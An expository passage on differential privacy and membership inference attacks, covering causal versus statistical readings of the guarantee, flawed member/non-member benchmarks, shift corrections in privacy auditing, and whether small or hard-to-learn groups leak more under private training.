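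Statisticians use the word conditioning for comparing cases in which Ada's answer happens to differ, and intervention for changing her answer by hand. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed a widely used theory of causation, "do" marks an intervention. Write O for the published output and D for one person's record. Tschantz, Sen and Datta prove that a procedure satisfies differential privacy, with a delta of zero, exactly when

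Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D = d′)]

for every output o, every pair of values d and d′, every person, and every population from which the records might come. The theorem does not assume that the records are independent. If conditioning replaces the interventions, the inequality follows from differential privacy only when the records are independent or the attacker already knows all the others. Researchers who expect the conditioning version therefore conclude that differential privacy assumes independence, and researchers who are content with the intervention version see no such assumption.

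Changing Ada's record cannot affect Byron's, because they are separate entries in a file. But if Ada's genes were different, Byron would inherit the difference, and it would reach the count through both of their records, so its effect could be as large as e^(2ε). Differential privacy therefore limits the effect of the data Ada hands in more tightly than the effect of what is true about her. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, makes the same distinction between secrets from you and secrets about you.

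This reading also explains the attacker's success with the 100 identical records, where the advantage in identifying members was 0.993 at an epsilon of 0.1. If every record has the value 1, changing one to 0 lowers the sum from 100 to 99 and the probability that the published number exceeds the attacker's threshold of 50 from 99.66% to 99.63%. The attacker learns from the other 99 records which population supplied the data, and the hundredth makes almost no difference.

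### The absent-record test

In a hypothetical example, hospital A has 10,000 patients and trains a model on 5,000 of them, chosen at random. An attack flags 90% of A's patients as members, whether or not their records were in the training data, and 10% of the patients at another hospital, B. The attack looks severe if its false positives are measured on B's patients, but harmless if they are measured on the A patients left out of training.

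If a model is trained on half of hospital A's patients, a tester who takes the non-members from hospital B finds a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, which is an advantage of 0.8. A tester who takes them from the other half of A's patients finds that both rates are 0.9, so the advantage is 0. If the model has an epsilon of 0.1, the theorem limits the advantage to 0.05, so the comparison with B seems to refute it, while the comparison within A is consistent with it.

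One can decide between the two readings by retraining the model without the target's record and checking whether the attack still flags the target as a member. Suppose the target is Maria, a patient whose record is among the 5,000. Because training is random, the tester trains many models with her record and many without it, then compares how often the attack flags her in each group. In this example, it flags her about 90% of the time in both. The attack is therefore detecting patients of hospital A, which it can do when the model is trained on only the other 4,999 records.

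Differential privacy limits how much these two frequencies can differ, whatever the other records look like. If the attack flags Maria in 50% of the models trained without her record, then at an epsilon of 0.1 it can flag her in at most about 55% of those trained with it. A rate of 80% would be good evidence that the training did not satisfy its stated guarantee. The absent-record test can therefore expose a faulty implementation, which the comparison with hospital B cannot.

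The test takes a lot of computation because it requires many models for each person. Hospital A can get an answer about its patients as a group with less computation by using the half of the records left out of training. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Mathieu Even and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which training is the treatment and records are randomly assigned to it. The comparison with hospital B is more like comparing people who take a drug with people in another town who do not. Even and colleagues point out that the analogy with a trial is imperfect, because all the selected records train the same model and each can affect the attack's scores on the others. They prove that the estimate is still reliable for attacks based on the model's loss, as long as no single record changes the loss on other records much.

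### Attacks that never look at the model

Researchers who study large language and image models often make the same mistake as the tester who used hospital B. They cannot retrain these models and often have no random sample of records that the developer held out of training. They therefore collect members from sources the developer probably used, and look for similar material the model cannot have seen.

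Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight datasets built this way. Their "blind" attacks use only the records and never query a model. If members and non-members came from the same population, a blind attack could do no better than guessing. On all eight, the blind attacks did better than the best published attacks, which had access to a model.

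The table shows five of the eight. The percentages are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, or 5% for WikiMIA.

| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 | Pages on events after the start of 2023 | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books that the site added before February 2019 | Books from the same period that it added later | 18.8% | 55.1% |
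| LAION-MI | Image captions written mostly in English | Captions translated into English by software | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Preprints, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The blind attacks are simple. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 found 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack. The figure in the table comes from a different blind attack, a classifier that only counts words. Among the preprints, a paper that cites nothing from 2022 or later is almost certainly older than March 2023, and this rule found 10.6% of members without any false positives. The captions in LAION-MI differ because the translation software rarely produces characters such as Cyrillic letters, which occasionally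 appear in the originals. The creators of the Gutenberg dataset carefully matched the books' publication dates, but the site had changed a link in the text it adds at the start of each book, so that it ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". With that text removed, a blind attack still found 16.6% of members.

These results show that the datasets cannot measure leakage, because a high score may come entirely from differences that are visible without the model. The models may still leak information about their training data. Their developers had not used differential privacy, so the results are not direct evidence about private training, but they do show how easily a competent tester can mistake a difference between two collections for evidence of membership. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text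 collection with an official test set.

*FiMMIA* (2025) describes a similar check, in which a small classifier uses only simple features of each text or image, and reports that most of the recent benchmarks it covers still have severe differences between members and non-members. It found LAION-MI mostly unaffected, whereas Das and colleagues found a problem there. The two results are compatible because the check in *FiMMIA* averages over all records, while Das and colleagues looked for the few captions that a blind attacker could identify with confidence.

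However, blind baselines cannot account for every attack on biased data. In the mixture game of Humphries and colleagues, a blind attacker gains nothing, so any advantage comes from the model. Defenders of the guarantee need the absent-record test to argue that this advantage is not leakage about Maria. A model trained without her record would show just as clearly which hospital trained it, so the attack would still flag her.

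### Correcting the comparison

Recent work tries to remove the misleading part of an attack's score when nobody can retrain the model. Even and colleagues train a classifier to predict, from a record's content alone, whether it belongs to the member or the non-member collection. They then give more weight to non-members that look most like members. In the hospital example, patients of B who closely resemble A's patients would count much more than the others.

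They tested the correction on their DP-SGD models and artificial data. Without it, the shift between members and non-members pushed the attack's results above the limit that differential privacy sets on any attack, but with it, the results stayed below that limit. This is the clearest experimental support for the view that the guarantee holds, because the private training was the same in both cases and only the treatment of the non-members differed. The experiment used a simple linear model and distributions that the researchers chose themselves.

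They also applied the method to more realistic models trained without differential privacy. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In one test, they fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and took the non-members from the second Trump administration. The correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result for held-out Biden-era titles. In a test on CIFAR-10 with different shares of noisy images among members and non-members, the correction lowered the AUC from about 0.72 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 in a fair comparison.

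The method works only if the two collections overlap. If no patient at hospital B resembles the typical patient at hospital A, weighting cannot make B's patients a fair comparison group, and the tester cannot tell how much of the score comes from the training data.

Auditors have the same problem when they use attacks to estimate epsilon. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* that the further apart the two distributions are, the weaker the conclusion about privacy that an audit can support. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between the populations as a second source of leakage in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, and work out how much of the attack's success it could explain. The resulting estimates are cautious, and Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy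 auditing without retraining* that they often fall close to zero when the populations differ a lot.

Yang and colleagues measured how large the error can be without correction. They report leakage as μ, the single parameter of the Gaussian formula that Gomez and colleagues recommend, where 0 means no leakage. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, μ was at least 0.76 in an audit with non-members from the same source, which corresponds to a best possible advantage of 0.30. The figure rose to 1.51, an advantage of 0.55, when the non-members were strongly brightened images, and to 2.00, an advantage of 0.68, when they came from a related collection, CINIC-10.

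Their own correction predicts the scores that unseen records resembling the members would have received, then subtracts an allowance for prediction errors. It gave 0.42 for the brightened images and 0.59 for CINIC-10, so it replaced an overestimate with an underestimate. They also admit that their theoretical guarantee depends on strong assumptions that are hard to check in practice. A random split is still far more reliable than any of these corrections.

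### When the hospital trains on all its patients

Suppose that hospital A in the invented example instead trains on all 10,000 of its patients. A then has no non-members, so a fair comparison within A is impossible. The attack still flags 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's. An attacker who thinks Maria is equally likely to be a patient of either hospital can now be 90% sure that her record was in the training data if the attack flags her. If A is an addiction clinic, the attacker has learned something she may badly want to hide.

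The absent-record test does not help her, because the attack would flag her even without her record. The attacker would wrongly conclude that her record was in the training data, but would still learn that she is a patient of the clinic. The training satisfied differential privacy and her record made almost no difference, but she is harmed anyway. Refusing to contribute her record would not have protected her, because the attacker would have learned the same thing from the other 9,999 records.

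A weaker version of the same harm occurs when hospital A trains on only half of its patients. Maria is equally likely to be a patient of either hospital, so the chance that she is a member is 25% before the attack. After the attack flags her, it is 45%. An advantage of 0 among A's own patients means only that the attack reveals nothing beyond which hospital she attends.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, accept that revealing membership can itself be harmful when the dataset comes from a sensitive setting such as an addiction programme. They doubt that these attacks are often a serious threat, partly because if the training data cover a whole population, as a census does, everyone is known to be a member and the attack reveals nothing. This holds for a census, because everyone knows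 who lives in the country, but not for the clinic, which may train on every patient without outsiders knowing who they are.

Humphries and colleagues also object to the test itself. They argue that in practice an owner trains one model on one dataset, and the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in that dataset and has no interest in what another model would have shown. This is a fair description of an attack. But a person deciding whether to hand over a record needs to know what difference it will make, and the absent-record test measures that difference.

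Tschantz, Sen and Datta think that both questions matter, and illustrate this with a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Had those researchers used differential privacy, each participant would know that their own photograph had little effect on the network. But anyone with the network could still use a photograph to guess the sexual orientation of the person in it, whether or not that person had taken part. Someone worried about this would gain little by declining to take part, and would have to persuade other people to decline too. On this account, the causal reading helps an individual decide whether to take part, while the statistical reading matters to the participants as a group.

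McSherry does not think differential privacy needs to prevent all such inferences. He calls protection against them "forgettability" and points out that it would also stop people from learning from data. In his view, people can perhaps expect privacy only for data they own, not for data about them. He challenged his critics to explain why forgettability is a kind of privacy at all, and in 2019 Tschantz, Sen and Datta knew of no paper that had explicitly answered him. Dwork and Naor's impossibility proof supports him only in part. It rules out protection against every inference by every attacker, but a narrower promise, such as hiding which clinic supplied the data, may still be possible.

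Kifer and Machanavajjhala start from a different requirement, that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who then become linked. Deleting Bob's record leaves that link in place, although it would not exist if Bob had never joined. Tschantz, Sen and Datta point out that a causal definition could cover this case too, by limiting the effect of Bob's joining instead of the effect of his record. So both sides could accept a causal definition and still disagree about which cause's effect it should limit. McSherry would limit the effect of the record that Maria hands over, while Kifer and Machanavajjhala's requirement would also cover what other patients' records reveal about her being at the clinic.

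## The view that one guarantee protects minority records less

The disputes over hospitals A and B do not arise if members and non-members are independent draws from one population. The ceiling on membership advantage then applies without modification, and a fair test measures real leakage. Some researchers argue that records from small classes are more exposed even then. They accept that the guarantee holds for every record, but point out that it only sets an upper limit, and that attacks come much closer to this limit for some records than for others. At an epsilon of 1 the ceiling is 0.46, so an attacker could have an advantage of 0.40 on patients with a rare disease and 0.02 on patients with a common one without contradicting the theorem.

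The difference between those two advantages, 0.38, is the minority gap. There is reason to expect a gap even when every record has the same epsilon, because records in a large class are harder to single out, and records that are hard for a model to learn leak closer to the limit the guarantee allows.

### A sum over one class

Suppose a trainer publishes the sum of the records in each class, after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each sum. Every record is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An attacker knows that Ana's record is +1 and wants to know whether it is in a class that has m other records.

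Ana's record raises the expected sum from 0 to 1. The attacker has to detect this shift against the trainer's noise and also against the other records, whose values they do not know. A sum of m such records has a standard deviation of √m. Variances add, so the published number varies with a standard deviation of √(s² + m), and the size of the shift relative to this variation is

signal = 1 / √(s² + m)

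The signal is on the same scale as the leakage parameter μ, and when it is small, the attacker's best possible advantage is about 0.4 times the signal. Differential privacy must also hold against an attacker who knows all the other records. For that attacker, the signal does not depend on m and reaches its maximum of 1/s, which is the same in every class.

The table compares a class with 25 other records and one with 2,500.

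| Noise s | Epsilon at a delta of 0.00001 | Ceiling on the signal | Signal with 25 others | Signal with 2,500 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | None | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.186 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

(With no noise, an attacker who knew the exact size of the class could also check whether the sum is odd or even. The example ignores this, and noise of 2 or more hides it.)

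Without noise, Ana's signal is ten times as strong in the small class as in the large one. With a noise of 10, her signal in the small class falls by more than half, to about 0.089, close to the ceiling of 0.1. It hardly changes in the large class, because the 2,500 other records already mask her more than the noise does. The gap between the classes in the attacker's best advantage shrinks from 0.072 to 0.028. The two signals are similar only at a noise of 50, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.06, far below the values used to train useful models. At an epsilon of 2, the noise barely changes the gap.

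All these signals are small, and an advantage of 0.07 on one published number arguably harms nobody, but real records contain many numbers. Suppose each record has 100 columns of +1 or −1 and the trainer publishes all 100 sums. The attacker can then check how well the sums match Ana's whole record, which multiplies the signal by 10. Without noise, the best advantage is 0.68 in the small class and 0.08 in the large one. To return to an epsilon of 2, the trainer must add noise of 20 to every column, which caps the advantage at 0.20. The attacker's advantage against Ana is then 0.19 in the small class, nearly the most the guarantee permits, and 0.07 in the large one.

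A defender of the guarantee can reply that the large class is safer only while the attacker doesn't know the other 2,500 records. If someone stole and published those records, the signal would rise to 1/s and Ana would be as exposed as a member of the small class. Differential privacy guarantees only the protection that would remain after such a theft, and that guarantee is the same for both classes.

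Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, prove a version of the class-sum result for a simple classifier, trained without privacy, that stores the average of each class and assigns a new example to the class whose average it matches best. If the false positive rate is fixed and each class has S records, then

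TPR − FPR ≈ (a constant for the record) / √S

A class with 100 times as many records therefore gives the attacker a tenth of the advantage, as in the first row of the table. Tobaben and colleagues attacked large pre-trained image models after fine-tuning them on many smaller datasets, and the results followed the same kind of law. The most exposed individual records also became safer as classes grew, but more slowly, and by extrapolation, protecting them adequately would take an extremely large dataset. The law may not hold for large networks trained from scratch.

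The constant in the formula depends on how far the record lies from the centre of its class. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) contains a similar result for published averages, including averages with Gaussian noise. The leakage about a record depends on its distance from the population's mean, relative to the population's variation in that direction. If people in a dataset are 1.70 metres tall on average with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, someone who is 2.05 metres tall is 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, while someone who is 1.75 metres tall is only half a standard deviation away. So an unusual record can be exposed even in a large class, and a small class can expose records that are ordinary. The experiments behind the paper's result used only simulated data.

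### Why the effect of a record scales with one over the group size

Most classifiers do not keep a separate sum for each class, since all the records influence the same parameters. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* that a record's effect on the model still depends on the size of its group.

They start from the difference that one record makes. Train a classifier on all n records, train it again without record z, and compare the scores that the two models give to z. Call the difference Δ. If it is large, the model is noticeably more confident about z when z was in the training data, which is what a membership inference attack looks for. A standard approximation from statistics, the influence function, estimates the size of Δ without any retraining:

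|Δ| ≈ (1/n) · |∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ|

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on z, which measures how strongly z pushes on the parameters. H is the average curvature of the loss over all the training records. It measures how strongly the data constrain the parameters, so its inverse H⁻¹ is large where the data constrain them weakly. The gradient ∇s measures how much the score of z changes when the parameters change.

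The curvature is an average over the records, so with two groups it splits into a weighted sum:

H = (n₀/n) · H₀ + (n₁/n) · H₁

Now suppose that, for the parameters that matter to group g, only the group's own records contribute any curvature. Then H is roughly (n_g/n) · H_g and its inverse is roughly (n/n_g) · H_g⁻¹. Substituting this into the first formula cancels n:

|Δ| ≈ (1/n_g) · |∇s · H_g⁻¹ · ∇ℓ|

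In the skin-cancer classifier with 9,800 photographs of light skin and 200 of dark skin, a photograph of dark skin has an effect proportional to 1/200, not 1/10,000. If the other factors are similar in both groups, removing a photograph of dark skin changes the model's score on that photograph 49 times as much as removing one of light skin changes the score on the light-skin photograph.

The weak point of the derivation is the supposition in the middle. Suleymanov and colleagues say that any one of three conditions is enough for it to hold. The groups may occupy different regions of the data, different parts of the model may specialise in different groups, or each group's own records may mainly determine the decision boundary near them. They consider these conditions realistic for data about people, where race and gender often go together with differences in other columns.

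The conditions fail if the group is 200 of the 10,000 photographs picked at random. Both groups then have the same curvature, H equals H_g, and each photograph's effect is proportional to 1/10,000. A small group is exposed only if the model has to learn something for that group alone. The derivation also assumes a smooth classifier, such as logistic regression, and groups whose data follow bell curves, so it is better evidence for a tendency than for the exact factor of 49.

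A factor of 49 in Δ also does not make an attack 49 times as successful. In the class-sum example, if the trainer publishes the class average instead of the sum, one record moves it by about 1/m, while the unknown values of the other records make it vary by about 1/√m. The ratio is about 1/√m, as it is for the sum. On this reasoning, the photographs of dark skin would have a signal about √49 = 7 times as strong before the trainer adds any noise.

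Suleymanov and colleagues also sketch the effect of private training, treating it as noise of a fixed size on the final parameters. This noise leaves Δ unchanged but makes it harder to detect. With enough noise, the attack fails for every group. They add that the noise reduces accuracy more in small groups, because the model has learned those groups' patterns less firmly.

Adding the same noise to every class's sum, though, puts more noise on the average of a small class. In the class-sum example, noise of 10 on the sum becomes noise of 0.4 on the average of 25 records and 0.004 on the average of 2,500. The extra noise keeps the small class's records under the ceiling, but it also makes the published average less accurate, hiding most of what it could have revealed about the class.

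### Why hard records keep large gradients

Every record contributes the same amount in the class-sum example, but contributions differ in DP-SGD because each record contributes its gradient, and gradients shrink as the model learns.

With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 minus the probability the model gives that class. This is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 0.97 at 3%, where the gradient of the whole network is usually long as well. Clipping shortens only gradients longer than C. If C is 1 and σ is 4, a record whose gradient reaches C contributes 1/4 of the noise's standard deviation in each step that includes it, while one with a gradient of length 0.05 contributes 1/80. An easy record soon contributes little, while a hard one keeps contributing the maximum for thousands of steps.

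Records from rare classes tend to be hard to learn. If each batch includes each record with a probability of 1%, a class with five records appears in only about one batch in twenty, and then usually contributes one gradient among hundreds from other classes. The model takes longer to learn the class, if it learns it at all, and its records' gradients stay large.

The standard guarantee is calculated as if every record had a gradient of length C at every step, regardless of these differences, because it must hold for the worst possible record. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the actual lengths instead. At every step of a training run, they calculated each record's leakage from the length of its clipped gradient, the noise and the sampling probability, then added up the leakage to get an individual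 epsilon. This can never exceed the epsilon stated for the whole procedure, because no clipped gradient is longer than C.

Calculating the exact gradient of every record at every step would take too long, so they updated the gradient lengths only a few times in each pass through the data and rounded them to multiples of 1% of C. For CIFAR-10, rounding cut the privacy calculation from over seven hours to under three seconds. They checked the estimates against exact calculations for 1,000 random records and found a correlation above 0.99.

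On CIFAR-10, with a stated epsilon of 7.8, individual epsilons ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. The median was 6.7, and about 35% of the images reached the stated value. MNIST's handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With a stated epsilon of 2.4, their median individual epsilon was 0.43, and only about 3% of the images reached the stated value. The guarantee is therefore pessimistic for nearly every digit, but not for about a third of the CIFAR-10 images.

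The average individual epsilon also varied by class, and was 44.2% higher for cat images (about 7.3) than for automobile images (about 5.1). Cats had the lowest test accuracy of the ten classes and automobiles the highest. The difference in epsilon barely changes the upper bound on membership advantage, which is above 0.98 at both values, but it greatly changes how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. If the two figures are treated as ordinary epsilons, an attacker who wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members could find up to 16% of the members at 5.1 and up to 99.9% at 7.3.

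Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, so the cats' high epsilon comes from difficulty rather than rarity. Yu and colleagues also trained models on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs in which the groups differ in size. For a gender classifier, individual epsilons ranged from 0.1 to 4.5. The average was 35.1% higher for Asian faces, the smallest group at about 2,000 images, than for Indian faces, which had about 2,800. Indian faces had the highest test accuracy even though there were two and a half times as many white faces, so group size cannot explain the whole pattern. Loss was a more consistent predictor. Records with a higher loss at the end of training had a higher individual epsilon, and the correlation between epsilon and the logarithm of the loss was above 0.9 on every dataset.

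An individual epsilon describes one training run and depends on the models that run produced, so a trainer cannot promise it in advance. It also depends on the private data, so publishing all the values would leak information. Yu and colleagues prove that the trainer can safely tell each person their own value, and they show how to publish averages and medians with a little added noise.

The clipping threshold, C, also affects individual epsilon. In a test on a smaller network, Yu and colleagues varied C relative to the median gradient length at the start of training. When they lowered it from 1.5 times the median to half the median, the average individual epsilon rose from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats and from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships. At a tenth of the median, nearly 70% of all images reached the stated maximum. A low threshold reduces the differences between records mainly by raising the epsilon of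 easy records to the level of hard ones.

Giving rare records more weight in training is a common way to improve accuracy for small groups, but Yu and colleagues warn that it would widen the difference in privacy. Suleymanov and colleagues are less certain. In their derivation, a larger weight multiplies a record's influence, but it also helps the model classify the group correctly, which shortens the gradients. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the model, and they found no uniform increase in risk in experiments with several methods for making classifiers fairer.

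### Attacks on ordinary models

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri and colleagues introduced the shadow-model attack and found that it was generally less precise for classes with more training data, though they described the relationship as complex.

Truex and colleagues tested the effect of class size directly by changing the size of only one class. They reduced the automobiles in CIFAR-10 to 1% of the training images, then raised their share in steps to 10%, where the dataset is balanced. At 10%, automobiles were harder to identify than the average image, which fits their low individual epsilon. At 5% or less, they were easier to identify than average, and the difference grew as their share fell. This is good evidence that class size itself affects exposure, because the images were of the same kind throughout and only their number changed.

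Their test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web photographs of people, produced the most striking figures, but it is harder to interpret. The attack was correct for 70.1% of the images overall.

| Images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| White people | 62.8% |
| Racial minorities | 89.9% |
| Men | 68.2% |
| Women | 76.9% |

If half of the images in each group were members, the accuracies for race correspond to advantages of 0.26 and 0.80. Women made up less than a quarter of the training images. But the groups differ in more than size. Photographs of one group may also be more varied or of lower quality, and Truex and colleagues did not vary the group sizes as they had with automobiles.

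Truex and colleagues also compared two training images, one of a person from a minority group and one of a white man. The classifier labelled both correctly with 99.99% confidence, but the attacker was 86% sure that the first was a member and only 56% sure of the second. Two photographs prove little, but they illustrate the explanation that Truex and colleagues prefer. High confidence on a minority record suggests that the model has memorised it, while high confidence on a majority record may only mean that the model was trained on many similar ones.

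In a third test, Truex and colleagues trained decision trees on the Adult data, where fewer than a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000. As they let the trees grow deeper and overfit more, the attack improved faster on these high earners than on the whole dataset.

Measuring attacks over the whole dataset can hide such differences. Lange, Heykeroth and Rahm (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, made the classes of four image datasets progressively smaller, so that in the most unequal version the smallest class had a tenth as many images as the largest. Against ordinary models, the likelihood-ratio attack found far more members in the small classes than in the others, but its average results over all classes barely changed with the imbalance.

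Lange and colleagues also found that smaller classes do not always leak more. When they shrank all the classes equally, attacks on ordinary models first became more successful and then less. They link the rise to overfitting and the later fall to the models' poor accuracy. A model that has learned very little from its training data may reveal little about it.

### Long-tailed data

Many real datasets have a few large classes and many tiny ones, a pattern known as a long tail. Hu, Pang and colleagues, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail*, built long-tailed datasets from CIFAR-10, with 2,500 training images in the largest class and steadily fewer in the others. In the most unequal version, the largest class was 500 times the size of the smallest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 100% of the members of the smallest class and 1% of those in the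 largest.

The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the class has only five training images (2,500 divided by 500). Hu and colleagues tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so there were also only about five non-members. That is too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. Wrongly flagging one of them would already give a rate of 20%, so "0.1%" can only mean that the attack flagged none. Even then, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

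The same problem affects a second finding. Hu and colleagues report that lowering the permitted false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% sharply reduced the attack's success in large classes but hardly changed it in small ones, and they interpret this as an additional risk for small classes. In the smallest class, which had 25 training images, the true positive rate was 45.5% at a false positive rate of 5% and stayed at 29.7% from 2% down to 0.1%. With about 25 non-members, one false positive is a rate of 4%, so every limit below 4% allows none. The true positive rate would therefore have stopped falling below 4% even if small classes carried no additional risk of this kind.

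The figures also do not rise steadily as the class shrinks. The attack found 60.7% of the members when the smallest class had 50 images, 29.7% when it had 25, and 100% when it had five. Hu and colleagues averaged their results over ten models and report narrow confidence intervals, but the intervals show how much the results varied between models and do not make the false positive rate easier to measure.

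The general direction is still convincing. In a balanced dataset of about the same total size, the attack found 9.7% of the members of the class that was smallest in the unequal versions, so all three figures for the reduced class are several times higher. The largest class became safer, and its rate fell from 17.1% in the balanced dataset to 1.0%. The same pattern appeared in a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 and in a collection of newsgroup posts. It persisted when the attacker did not know which classes were small and trained the shadow models on balanced data. In that case, the attack was much weaker on the large classes but only slightly weaker on the small ones.

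One experiment by Hu and colleagues helps to separate difficulty from class size. In the most unequal dataset, a network trained from scratch classified only 3.5% of the test images in the smallest class correctly. A large pre-trained model, fine-tuned on the same data, got more than 90% right in every class, so the smallest class was no longer hard. Yet the attack found at least 54% of the smallest class's members with each of six fine-tuning methods, while in the largest class it did about as well as random guessing. The test has the same handful of images as before, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the result suggests that having few similar records in the training data exposes a record even when the model classifies its class well. Hu and colleagues connect the exposure of small classes with Vitaly Feldman's theory that a model sometimes has to memorise rare examples to be accurate.

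Records that are hard to learn can also be more exposed when class sizes are equal. CIFAR-10 has as many cat images as ship images, but when Yu and colleagues ran a loss-threshold attack on models trained without privacy, it correctly identified whether an image was in the training data for about 79.7% of cats and 61.4% of ships. Cats also had higher individual epsilons than ships in private training. However, the same attack was close to guessing on every class of the privately trained models, so the researchers could not use it to confirm that higher epsilons led to more successful attacks there.

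### What Truex and colleagues measured under private training

Truex and colleagues studied both class imbalance and private training, but their results do not support the claim that differential privacy fails minority classes. Their attack results for automobiles, faces and high earners all come from models trained without differential privacy. For the privately trained models, they measured the loss of accuracy but did not run attacks class by class.

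They trained private models on CIFAR-10 in two series. In one, they kept epsilon at 1,000 and reduced automobiles from 10% of the training images to 2%. In the other, they kept automobiles at 2% and varied epsilon from 10 to 1,000. They compared each model with a non-private one trained on the same data and recorded the drops in overall accuracy and in the F-1 score for automobiles. The F-1 score combines the share of the model's "automobile" answers that are correct with the share of automobiles it finds.

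When automobiles were rare, they lost much more than the dataset as a whole, and the difference narrowed as their share approached 10%. It persisted even at an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^1000, a number with 435 digits. Truex and colleagues chose such high values because earlier work had found that the same network learned nothing useful at an epsilon of 1, and they found the same in their own tests.

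They call the result a catch-22 because the class that attackers can identify most easily also loses the most accuracy under private training. Both findings are well supported, but the first is about models trained without privacy. A private model that has barely learned to recognise automobiles may leak less about them than an ordinary model. Or it may still expose them, because the few automobiles in the training data keep producing large gradients throughout training and have few similar images to mask them. Accuracy figures cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

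## Does the minority gap survive private training?

Unlike Truex and colleagues, several teams have attacked privately trained models group by group. Most found that private training greatly shrinks the minority gap. On data about people, the remaining gap at moderate epsilon is usually at most one or two percentage points of advantage. Some larger gaps in the literature are probably measurement errors.

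Some studies report attack accuracy, the share of correct guesses about members and non-members together, where random guessing scores 50%. Others report advantage. If a group has as many members as non-members, the advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so a gap of 1 point in accuracy is a gap of 2 points, or 0.02, in advantage.

### Two early studies that disagreed

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy for All*, trained decision trees on the Adult census data, two sets of records on criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS and Broward) and hospital discharges from Texas. A decision tree sorts records by a series of questions, and the researchers made the trees private by adding Laplace noise to the counts used to choose each question and each final answer. They deliberately let the trees overfit to make them vulnerable to the attack, and gave the attacker 15% of the real training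 records to learn from. They used epsilons from 0.01 to 100, ran every setting 25 times, and compared men with women and black people with everyone else.

Private training had no consistent effect on the gap. On Adult, it stayed below 0.04. The gap between men and women was at least 0.1 on Broward and COMPAS, with and without privacy, and on the hospital data it rose from almost nothing to as much as 0.2. The smaller group was not always more exposed. Men outnumber women in all four datasets, but on Adult and Broward the attack found a larger share of the men.

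However, these gaps compare only true positive rates. Suppose an attack flags 70% of women and 50% of men, whether or not they are in the training data. The gap in true positive rate is 0.2, although the attack cannot tell members from non-members. Something similar happened on COMPAS as a whole, where the attack found more members as epsilon fell because it labelled more records as members, including non-members. On all four datasets, the share of correct "member" answers fell to about half at the strongest privacy settings, which is what guessing achieves. The gap of 0.2 on the hospital data may therefore mean only that the attack flags one gender more readily. The stated epsilons may also be too low, because the printed algorithm appears to use the full epsilon at every level of the tree. If so, a tree of depth 8 would have a total epsilon nine times the stated one.

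Two years later, three of the same researchers reached a very different result in *Understanding Disparate Effects of Membership Inference Attacks and Their Countermeasures* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2022). The team trained neural networks on Adult, Broward and the hospital data, with epsilons from 0.3 to 5. Their attacker was a second neural network trained on half of the real members and half of the real non-members. They repeated each attack 25 times and counted correct guesses about both members and non-members, which avoids the problem with the decision trees. They called the gap in attack accuracy between two groups "privacy-leakage disparity".

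The gap was largest on Adult, among people in the smaller income class (judging by the counts, those who earn more than $50,000). The table shows the attack's accuracy on this class by race, with the number of training records in each group.

| Epsilon | Smaller racial group (495) | Larger racial group (5,111) | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 69.8% | 57.3% | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 52.1% | 51.3% | 0.8 |
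| 3 | 51.9% | 51.3% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 51.0% | 50.7% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 50.2% | 50.6% | 0.4, reversed |

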